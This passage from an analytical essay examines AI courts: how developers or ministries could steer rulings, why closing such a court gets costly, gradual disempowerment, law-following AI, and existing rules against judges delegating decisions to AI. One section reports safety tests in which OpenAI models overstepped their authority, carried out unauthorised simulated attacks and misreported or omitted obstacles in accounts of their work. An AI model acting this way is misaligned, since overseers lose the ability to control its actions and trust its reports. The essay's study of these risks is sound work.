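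Influence over one human judge affects far fewer cases. If 500 judges split 200,000 rent disputes a year evenly, each decides 400. Someone who bribes one judge affects 0.2% of the cases, and lawyers may notice that she rules differently from her colleagues. To have the same effect as the ministry's sentence, the briber would have to corrupt all 500 judges and trust them all to keep quiet.

Judicial independence normally means that a government can't dismiss a judge, cut her pay or tell her how to rule because it dislikes her decisions. These protections assume a judge who can lose her job and whose thinking the government can't directly change. If a government disliked an AI court's rulings, it could order an update to the system and describe the change as maintenance, without having to punish anyone.

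Supporters could fairly reply that parliaments also change the law for every case at once, and that one set of instructions is easier to inspect than the prejudices of 500 judges. But a parliament debates its changes in public and usually applies them only to the future. Publishing the instructions would bring an AI court closer to that standard, though testers could still find the effects of retraining only by rerunning old cases.

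The developer of an AI court would have the most influence over cases where the law is unclear. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training an AI model with the way judges decide new cases. When the precedents support more than one answer, a judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. A model has to make similar choices, and developers try to guide them by training it on values such as fairness. A company's idea of fairness could therefore decide disputes that the legislature didn't foresee.

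AI companies already write "constitutions" for their models, and these affect what people around the world can say and learn. Abiri argues that rules with this much public effect need "public authorship", meaning that they come from institutions the public recognises as its own. Some technology companies have tried to make such power acceptable by imitating courts. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can help justify how a company uses its power over speech, but can't justify the company having that power.

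Abiri is concerned with perceived legitimacy, but his point also applies to normative legitimacy. If a supplier had written the sentence about tenants, a fair appeals process would not have given the supplier the right to write it. Abiri would put companies' rulebooks under binding public law and give the people they affect ways to challenge and shape them.

Putting a ministry in charge would not be enough to ensure public control. Abiri draws on work by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who warn that agencies may start making rules by updating a model instead of consulting the public. A ministry has a better claim than a company to speak for the public, but that claim depends on the ministry following the procedures through which the public controls it.

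Relying on a few suppliers would add to the problem. OpenAI now offers a version of its newest model configured for lawyers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If lawyers for a landlord and a tenant both used it, and the court used a closely related model, one company's training choices could influence both sides' arguments and the ruling.

### The cost of going back

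A legislature that disliked its AI court could vote to close it, but it might not be able to afford to.

Suppose 100 judges each decide 500 small claims a year, or 50,000 in total. An AI court takes over, and because claims are now quick and almost free, people bring 150,000 a year. The government cuts the number of judges to 20. If it then had to switch the AI court off, those 20 could decide 10,000 claims a year, and the backlog would grow by 140,000 a year. Even if it rehired the other 80, the backlog would grow by 100,000 a year.

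Many of the extra claims would come from people who couldn't afford to go to court before, and helping them is one of the best reasons to have the system. But the system becomes harder to close as it helps more of them.

Money alone would not bring back human judges, because courts often recruit them from experienced lawyers, many of whom learned their trade on small cases. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how skills could decline even before a machine takes over a job. If people expect AI to do the work, they have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to train them, so AI becomes more necessary. A law student who expects software to decide rent disputes within ten years may sensibly specialise in something else.

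No country has replaced its judges with AI, so nobody knows how fast the judges' skills would fade. A court could slow the loss by keeping some judges at work on ordinary cases, but this would reduce the savings.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats too many people may run short of revenue or find that its police refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to restrain themselves, even if elections continued. Their closest existing example is states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so depend less on their citizens.

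A government that wants to evict its critics needs judges to sign the orders and bailiffs to carry them out, and some may refuse. An AI court would remove the judges' chance to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that law written and interpreted by AI could become so complex that people could no longer deal with it directly.

At first, crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve while citizens gradually lost their influence over the state. If so, shorter queues and fewer wrong rulings would not be evidence that an AI court was still under public control. A better test would be whether the court's rulings changed when voters changed the law.

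The argument is based on history and reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of AI in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend those profits influencing governments and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they treat technology as the main force in history and underestimate people's ability to resist it. He thinks they include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it, and leave out political conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

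Jedlička is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail, for instance because police with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them. This explanation gives little reason to expect people to stay passive in the early years, when they can still vote, strike and sue. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, so a government's need for taxes can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive to its citizens.

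People in Australia and the Netherlands have successfully challenged automated government systems. After a woman sued, the Australian government admitted that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, and a Dutch coalition defeated the law behind SyRI. Both cases went before human judges. Automating the courts is therefore riskier than automating most other institutions, because it could weaken people's means of challenging the rest.

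### When a system exceeds its instructions

People could also lose control if the system did things that nobody had authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In tests the model had sometimes gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

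A judge's authority has limits too. In a civil case, she normally decides only the dispute that the parties bring, on evidence that both have had a chance to challenge. An AI court that exceeded these limits might hear a claim for unpaid rent and order an eviction that the landlord never requested. One that misreported its work might leave half of the tenant's photographs unopened but write that it had considered all the evidence, and an appeal judge who believed this would have no reason to check.

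OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model that could use tools, not an AI judge. A system that could only read case files and write rulings would have fewer ways to overstep its authority, and bailiffs could refuse to enforce any order that wasn't on a fixed list of permitted ones. Misreporting is harder to prevent, because a model can write a false sentence without any special access.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up whenever a task becomes difficult. Legal systems face a similar choice. In some countries judges look for evidence themselves, while in others they leave this mostly to the parties. A company that set this balance when training an AI judge would be deciding a question of court procedure.

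Tests for overstepping can also disagree about which model is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute ran different tests using simulated cyberattacks, and GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and signs that the scenario was a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour. Even so, a ministry that had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too much confidence in it.

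In some runs, GPT-6 Astra took an action that its written reasoning had identified as out of scope, on the ground that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This is roughly the rule for private citizens, who may do whatever the law doesn't prohibit, but a court may do only what the law authorises.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. An AI court with the same tendency could issue rulings that don't mention evidence it failed to read.

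OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and gave up a planned launch, which is encouraging in one respect. But the company was applying its own standard, and it could wait because customers still had other models. A country that found such a fault in its AI court after dismissing its judges might have to choose between faulty rulings and no rulings.

### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and the law may punish her if she doesn't. If AI agents obeyed every order, a lawless leader could use them to carry out orders that human officials might refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the law impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them the rights of legal persons.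 They are especially concerned about agents that exercise government power.

The proposal would restore some of the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. For example, an AI agent in a tax office could refuse to target a minister's critics, as a brave official does now.

Training an AI to obey the law is a limited safeguard. Developers who can't yet make a model reliably stay within a user's instructions can't promise that it will obey every law. Anyone who can retrain the model might be able to remove its tendency to obey the law. And a government with a large enough majority could make abuses legal before ordering them.

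Law-following AI is also limited because the law often has gaps. Caputo, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, doubts that lawmakers can write rules that settle every new situation in advance. An AI agent in a tax office can try to predict how a court would fill a gap, and a court can correct the agent if it is wrong. An AI system acting as the final court could not look to a higher court for the answer or be corrected by one, since everyone else would have to follow its reading of the law. The idea of law-following AI is therefore more useful for agents that work for a ministry or the police than for an AI judge.

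Suppose a parliament votes to close its AI court, and the company that runs the court claims the vote was unconstitutional. A law-following system would accept closure if the vote was valid, but someone has to decide whether it was. If the AI court had the final word on the constitution, it would be ruling on its own existence. A human judge would normally have to step aside from a case about whether she keeps her job. The country would need human judges to hear this case, but the AI court might have replaced them all.

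## What limits do laws and courts now set?

Most of the rules that would stop an AI system from deciding court cases rest on the principle of non-delegation, which is much older than computers. Under this principle, a person given the power to decide may not hand the decision to someone or something else. For example, a judge can't have her clerk decide a rent dispute and then just sign the order, however capable the clerk is.

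These rules differ in legal force. Statutes and court judgments are binding, and so are treaties for the states that ratify them. In judicial guidance, senior judges tell their colleagues what to do. A judge who ignores it may face criticism or discipline, but her ruling isn't necessarily invalid. Soft law, such as guidelines from a United Nations (UN) agency, isn't binding, though courts may draw on it when they interpret binding rules.

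### The award that cited imaginary cases

The clearest test of the non-delegation rule so far is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

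Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health agency for 23 months in which it had beds available but received no payment. Its contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days. Osman gave notice nearly three years after the agency's final refusal, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late.

Osman couldn't appeal, because arbitral awards in Quebec are final. A court can annul one only on a short list of grounds, which doesn't include a mistake about the law or the use of AI. The list does include a failure to follow the agreed procedure, so Sheehan had to decide whether that procedure required the arbitrator to do the work himself.

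He gave several reasons for this. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten names and could expect a decision from him. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only his own opinion. Writing reasons also tests the decision, since someone who tries to justify a first impression may discover that it was wrong. Sheehan still allowed decision-makers to use clerks, research assistants and translators, provided they remain responsible for the reasons.

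The evidence of delegation was in Jeanniot's footnotes, which cited one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award to support his own reasoning. None of them existed as cited, and the reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. The agency objected that Sheehan needed to hear from an expert before concluding that anyone had used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and he thought the fictitious citations made his conclusion inevitable.

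The conclusion does not seem inevitable. Fictitious citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but an arbitrator could make up his own mind at the hearing and then ask a chatbot for authorities to support his decision. That would be careless, but he would still have decided who won. The annulment is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the parties were owed real reasons and didn't get them.

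Jeanniot's result may well have been right. Sheehan had already rejected the claimants' other argument, because Quebec's Court of Appeal accepts contractual notice periods of this kind. He annulled the award anyway, which fits proceduralism better than instrumentalism. But he also considered the outcome. He thought a more careful look at the case law might have led the arbitrator to reconsider, and that the breach had therefore probably affected the result.

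However, Sheehan wrote in the judgment that an award could survive if the arbitrator had made only minimal use of AI or used it on a minor issue. He added that an appeal court might uphold a correct decision despite such a breach, because its job is to look for errors, but he didn't have to decide that point. If he is right, a litigant whose judge secretly let a machine decide the case could have no remedy as long as the machine got the law right.

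### California's ban

California has gone further and put the rule in a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) quotes the new section on arbitrators, which bars them from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to a generative AI tool. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

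"Any part" is a broad phrase. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot to summarise 400 pages of submissions lets it select the facts she will notice. A strict court might call that a part of deciding, while a lenient one might say that the decision begins only when she weighs the facts.

The difference matters for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts awards in construction disputes for a human to review. While the bill was still before the legislature, the Daily Journal predicted that it would make the tool "virtually unusable" in California. Mayer Brown treats the question as open, because the parties consent and a person has to validate every award. The stricter view seems to fit the natural meaning of "any part" better, because the tool evaluates the claims before the human does.

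If that view prevails, the ban might prevent two companies in California from using the tool, even though both want the faster procedure and would give up only their own rights. The association estimates that the tool shortens a small construction case without live witnesses from 60–75 days to 30–45.

The statute is also narrow because it covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio. A program that gives an arbitrator only a number, such as a risk score, would seem to fall outside it.

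The statute also places few requirements on judges. An earlier version would have required them to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) doesn't include that duty. Instead, the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, must publicly revisit one of its existing standards. Lawyers, by contrast, must verify every citation and disclose their use of AI in court filings, although the law doesn't prescribe what a disclosure should contain, according to Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026).

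### What binds a judge?

The limits on judges' use of AI come mostly from guidance written by other judges. In England and Wales, the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* guidance covers clerks, assistants and legal advisers as well as judges. Sir Colin Birss's position statement of October 2026 adds that AI must not determine the outcome of a case. According to Legal Cheek, it also forbids AI to displace "judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion" and requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. New tools will need approval through a central steering group.

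The statement allows a great deal of assistance. Birss himself used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. A judge who doesn't know the answer could approve a fluent paragraph without being able to tell whether it is right. The reported text doesn't specify how long a review must take, so a judge with 1,000 recommendations to approve could formally comply by skimming them. English guidance also hasn't generally required judges to tell the parties how they prepared a judgment.

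Under judicial rules in Canada and China, a computer program would have no right to decide cases even if it outperformed every judge in the country. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which Sheehan quoted, forbid judges to delegate their decisions to an assistant or a computer program "regardless of their capabilities". China's highest court has a similar rule, which applies however far the technology advances.

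In the United States, someone who suspects a judge of letting AI decide a case can't expect to win damages from the judge. Judges are immune from such lawsuits, even when they act maliciously, unless they clearly lack jurisdiction or their act isn't judicial. T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to rule on motions in his family court case. He argued that a ruling made without human thought isn't a judicial act.

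Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed Phillips's complaint on 12 August 2026. She looked at the kind of act involved, and issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). Phillips had also cited no authority showing that Parlade lacked jurisdiction.

Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that *Phillips v. Parlade* doesn't settle whether judges may use AI in this way. Navarro assumed that the accusation was true only to decide whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and Berman adds that no fact in her decision supports it. Immunity exists so that judges can rule without fear of being sued by everyone who loses. Even a judge who takes a bribe keeps it, though she can still go to prison. But the result does remove one way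 of enforcing the non-delegation rule.

Other American judges have issued warnings. In February 2026 a federal appeals court adopted a senator's phrase that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court was discussing a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI in some of his work on a Texas election case, though the court wasn't certain that the interview concerned the case before it.

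### New York's bill on invented law

Senator Michelle Hinchey's bill, introduced in the New York Senate on 16 November 2026, would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their rulings and add a penalty for those who do. It would not prohibit AI, despite the headline of the Post Journal's report, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026) describes a bill covering judges who knowingly or recklessly use fabrications that could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. Fabrications include invented cases and seriously false descriptions of real ones. The article also cites a Reuters count of at least three American cases in which judges acknowledged AI fabrications in their rulings. Under the bill, offenders could face sanctions or a referral for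 possible impeachment, according to Berg (2026), in *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority*. But the bill wouldn't automatically reverse the faulty ruling, and it was still in committee in mid-November.

Hinchey's bill would not cover a New York judge who lets a chatbot decide a case, as long as she checks that every citation is real before signing. It would cover a judge who spends a week on her decision but recklessly leaves in one invented precedent that a clerk got from a chatbot, even though she gave away far less of her authority.

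New York's court system adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that bars AI from making decisions and keeps judges responsible for their opinions, according to CMM LLP's *NY Courts Issue Interim Policy on Judges’ Use of AI*. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* observes that the courts' AI policies largely repeat existing ethical duties and that questions remain about how courts will enforce those duties.

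### The European Union

The European Union (EU) regulates some uses of AI in courts without banning them. Its AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The same category includes similar tools for arbitration and other out-of-court settlement, but not purely administrative tools, such as a program that removes names from judgments.

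High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions. The supplier must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that a person can override it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. A court that uses such a system to help make decisions about people must tell them, and anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask what role the system played.

The Act's clearest statement against AI judges is that final decision-making must remain a human activity. This statement is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the binding articles, but a recital can't create a prohibition on its own. AI judging isn't on the Act's list of banned practices. The closest item is a ban on using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

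The high-risk duties also haven't started. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in courts.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right would normally cover a machine's final ruling in a civil case. But the article has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament could try to use the last exception to set up an AI small-claims court, but it would have to show that the court respected the right to a fair trial. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal justice.

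In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign everything. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Arguably, a recommendation is equally decisive if a judge almost always adopts it. The case was about loans, so judges might not apply its reasoning to their own rulings, but it comes closer than any other rule in this section to covering decisions that a person formally makes but in practice leaves to a system. A system with human review can also be unlawful on other grounds. Analysts reviewed SyRI's results, but a Dutch court still found that the law behind it violated the right to private life.

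### Treaties and international guidelines

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 5 requires participating states to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including judicial independence and access to justice. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and they can choose which measures to take.

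Both sides of the dispute could rely on Article 5. An opponent of AI courts could argue that judicial independence means little if a ministry can retrain the AI judge. A supporter could answer that a tenant who waits two years for a hearing has no real access to justice. The article doesn't rank judicial independence and access to justice, or explicitly prohibit delegating a ruling.

In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, published guidelines for using AI in courts. They describe AI as an aid to judges and call for human oversight and openness about its use. The guidelines are not legally binding.

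Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. Her reports don't bind national courts, but if those courts accepted her reading, an existing human right would rule out fully automated justice without any new law on AI. The main UN treaty on civil rights guarantees a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal", and its drafters had no reason in 1966 to specify that the tribunal be human. Their silence could mean that they assumed judges are people, or that only the three listed qualities matter.

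Her claim also leaves open whether "access" requires a human judge from the start or only a right of appeal to one. A default ruling by a machine could be lawful only if the right of appeal is enough.

### India's draft rules

India's Supreme Court has proposed the most detailed rules for courts. Its draft regulations, published on 3 June 2026, would cover every court in the country, along with tribunals that decide cases. They were not binding when the consultation ended in July. According to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*, they would take effect in the Supreme Court on a date set by the Chief Justice of India, and in each High Court's area on a date set by that court's chief justice.

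The draft would require courts to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably reduces delay or improves access to justice, which makes sense given the country's backlog. But courts could not reach any outcome solely on the basis of AI-generated information or "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone", as quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026).

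The Indian draft would prohibit some uses of AI even when a judge makes the decision. Courts could not use AI to score the risk that a defendant will flee or reoffend, to assess whether someone should get bail, or to judge whether a witness is credible. They also could not use a system that nobody can explain in a matter affecting personal liberty. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, by contrast, allowed a secret risk score as long as a judge made the decision. Under a ban, nobody would have to work out how much a score influenced the judge, but courts would lose any chance of the gains that researchers found in simulations of bail.

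The draft rules would require lawyers and litigants to declare any use of AI when they file documents, according to Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts*. Courts would have to inform the parties when an AI tool "materially" assists the court. A person harmed by a prohibited use could apply for an order, but the application would go to the court that used the system, as Sagus Legal's *Supreme Court Publishes Draft AI Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence* notes, so that court would be investigating itself, at least at first.

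### The rules compared

| Rule | Who it binds | What they may not delegate | What they must disclose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (court duties start December 2027) | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | No binding ban; a recital reserves the final decision for humans | That a high-risk system helped make the decision | An explanation; a complaint to a regulator |
| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data | Serious decisions based solely on automation, with exceptions | The logic behind such decisions | Human review in some cases; complaint; lawsuit |
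| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify it | Nothing specific | Enough information to contest a decision | Whatever national law provides |
| England and Wales position statement (guidance) | Judges | The outcome, reasoning, analysis and discretion | No general duty to tell the parties | Ordinary appeal |
| California SB 574 (from January 2027) | Arbitrators | Any part of decision-making, to generative AI | AI-generated information from outside the record | Possible challenge to the award |
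| *ARIHQ* (Quebec judgment) | The parties to that case; a precedent for other arbitrations | The decision and its reasons | Not addressed | Annulment, if the breach is serious |
| New York bill (not law) | Judges | Nothing; it bans fabricated authority | No duty reported | Discipline, without automatic reversal |
| India's draft (not in force in July 2026) | Courts and tribunals | Any outcome reached by AI alone | Material help from AI | Application to the court that used the system |
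| UNESCO guidelines (soft law) | Nobody | The judge's decision, as advice | Use of AI, as advice | None |

Most of the rules that address the decision itself require a human to make it and answer for it, but they differ on how much AI may help. California's "any part" is much stricter than India's "alone" or the GDPR's "solely". A court could try to satisfy either of those by having a person approve the AI's result.

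### How would anyone prove it?

A non-delegation rule is only useful if someone can tell when a judge has broken it, and these rules do little to make that possible.

Suppose two judges hear the same rent dispute. The first asks a language model who should win, reads its draft, finds it plausible and signs. The second studies the file, decides that the tenant should win, and asks the model to write up her reasons. Only the first judge has delegated her decision, but the two rulings could be identical, in which case the landlord couldn't tell from the text whether the judge had delegated it.

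Osman could challenge its award because the citations were false. Such evidence will become rarer as legal research tools improve and decision-makers learn to check references. An arbitrator who delegates everything to a system that cites only real cases would leave none of the clues that Sheehan relied on. The rule would then catch careless people more often than those who had handed over the most authority.

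Judges normally can't be questioned about how they reached a decision. Sheehan treated the secrecy of deliberations as a reason against delegation because it excludes outsiders from the decision. But secrecy also prevents the parties from finding out whether an outsider, human or AI, was involved.

Records could settle some cases about whether a person or an AI made a decision. The JudgeGPT researchers saw from judges' prompts that they sometimes asked it how to rule. Litigants usually can't see such prompts, and a judge who used a public chatbot on her own phone might leave no record for the court to search. The Canadian immigration cases that the agency cited in *ARIHQ* were easier to settle. They concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' files to immigration officers, and the courts rejected the challenges because the evidence showed that an officer had made each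 decision.

Disclosure duties help only if people comply. A judge who has broken the rule has a strong reason not to mention it, and an honest judge may not know she has broken it. She could read a recommendation, feel she agrees with it, and sincerely report that the decision was her own.

A challenger also has to show how much help is too much. If a judge follows a system's recommendation in 990 of 1,000 cases, she may be approving whatever it produces, or she may have checked every file and the system may be very good. A court can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. Even if it could, the rate would be evidence of her general habits, and the landlord needs to prove what happened in his case.

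## Which rules would keep the benefits and leave authority with the public?

Under most existing rules, judges should not hand their decisions to a machine, but litigants can rarely prove that a judge has done so. A country could instead let AI make some decisions openly, under rules that allow the public to limit the system and shut it down. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls the choice between human and AI judges a "democratic question". He thinks the people, particularly taxpayers, should answer it rather than judges.

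### Abiri's three principles

Abiri proposes three principles for AI systems that govern people: integration, familiarity and contestation. He is concerned with perceived legitimacy, which leaves open whether the principles would also make an AI court's power rightful.

Integration means institutions the public already recognises should write the system's rules. For a rent court, Parliament or a public committee would adopt the system's instructions, give reasons for them, revise them on a fixed schedule and respond to anyone who petitions for a change. A ministry could then no longer quietly add an instruction that makes every tenant who complained by phone lose their case.

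Making rules through a public committee takes time. In 2016 Briggs recommended a committee to write rules for online courts before the technology arrived. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2022, and by May 2026 the committee still hadn't issued any final rules. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a committee that slow would either leave the court with an outdated system or start approving updates without studying them.

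Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people already know how to use. The court would publish a short rulebook in plain language, log every change and announce important ones in advance. Under Abiri's test, ordinary people must be able to find the rules, understand what the system does and predict its rulings well enough to act. A tenant with a broken boiler should be able to learn, before she picks up the phone, that she must complain in writing. But a language model may not follow its rulebook, so someone also has to test whether it does.

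Familiar legal forms can make bad government look acceptable. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was online censorship. Orderly rules are therefore not evidence that an AI court is just.

Abiri wants people to be able to challenge decisions easily, with a published deadline for the review and a remedy if they succeed. He would also guarantee reviewers access to the system's records and have the court publish how appeals changed its rules, which might have helped the victims of Robodebt who never appealed. He warns that appeals become merely for show if the organisation under review controls which cases the reviewers may hear and what they may see.

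Contestation probably contributes most to normative legitimacy, because it gives the losing party some power over the result. Integration helps by keeping the rules under public control. But the three principles don't determine which decisions a machine may make.

### A right to a human decision, or to a better one?

One proposed rule would give everyone a right to a human decision, at least when the stakes are high. The EU's data protection law contains a version of this right, with exceptions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for it: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and the effects on society as a whole. He concluded that none justifies a general right.

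Huq points out that officials often decide without giving reasons, and that people choose an algorithm's goals and data before it runs, so its decisions also involve human judgment. He also doubts that individual rights do much to correct an imbalance of power between citizens and the state. Human decisions can also be worse than an algorithm's. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes because residents objected to it, and the people who took over found far fewer.

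Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Besides accurate probabilities, he would require that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the industry's normal performance standards, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality.

He would enforce this right mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. He explains why he distrusts individual appeals in a shorter essay in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. When an algorithm sets exam grades, for instance, wealthy parents may be the most likely to appeal, and some will get a correct low grade raised. Appeals could add mistakes and widen the gap between rich and poor.

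This is a strong argument for audits, but a weak one against appeals. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Even an excellent system would sometimes be wrong about someone like her, and its good audit results would not get that person housing assistance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions as well as regulation of whole systems. That seems right, since audits can find patterns that no single claimant could see but may miss isolated mistakes that an appeal can correct.

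Huq's view also supports less AI authority in courts than its name suggests. He would limit machines to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data, and would keep them away from moral judgments. He thinks this excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial, but not predictions about bail.

### Decisions a machine may never make

Five more specific rules for an AI court could require a list of decisions it may never make, informed consent, an appeal in which a human decides the case afresh, published and tested models, and an expiry date.

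A list of decisions reserved for humans would answer the objection that nobody takes responsibility when a machine punishes someone. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that Vos wants society to settle urgently which decisions humans should always make. Imprisonment is the clearest candidate, and removing a child from her parents is another. The drawback is that serious criminal cases, where delay does some of the most harm, would still have to wait for a judge.

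A government could evade the list by splitting a decision in two. Suppose an AI court orders a man to stay away from his neighbour's house, and a judge later jails him for breaking the order. Although the judge chose to imprison him, his conduct was punishable only because of the AI court's order. The law should therefore require the judge to decide afresh whether the order was justified before she jails anyone for breaking it.

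### Consent and a fresh appeal

Outside the list, both parties could choose between the machine and a judge, with the same fee and wait. This addresses the worry that a majority might give away an individual's right to a fair hearing. Vos thinks an AI can probably never be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under the European Convention, though he acknowledges that some disagree.

Making the wait for a judge equal to the wait for the machine takes the most resources. If a judge takes two years and the machine takes a week, a claimant who needs the money has little choice but to use the machine, and a defendant who owes it has a good reason to ask for a judge, since that delays payment. The court must therefore use some of the time the machine saves to shorten the queue for judges.

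People also can't consent to something they don't know about. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that litigants won't know whether it is reviewing their case. That tool assists judges, but if a court also didn't tell litigants when a machine was ruling on their case, they couldn't consent to it.

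Even well-informed consent can favour one side. A landlord with 500 cases a year will learn which disputes the machine tends to decide his way, and he can ask for a judge in the others. His tenants, who may come to court only once in their lives, can't do this. The court could make frequent litigants choose between the machine and a judge once a year, for all their cases.

An appeal to a human judge gives the loser a person who must listen to her and answer for the result. The judge must hear the evidence and decide the case afresh. Many ordinary appeals only look for errors and mostly leave the lower court's findings of fact alone. If appeals from an AI court worked that way, the machine would in effect make the final decision on facts such as whether a tenant paid her rent. Vos asks whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. It is hard to see why it should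 not for people who did not freely choose the machine.

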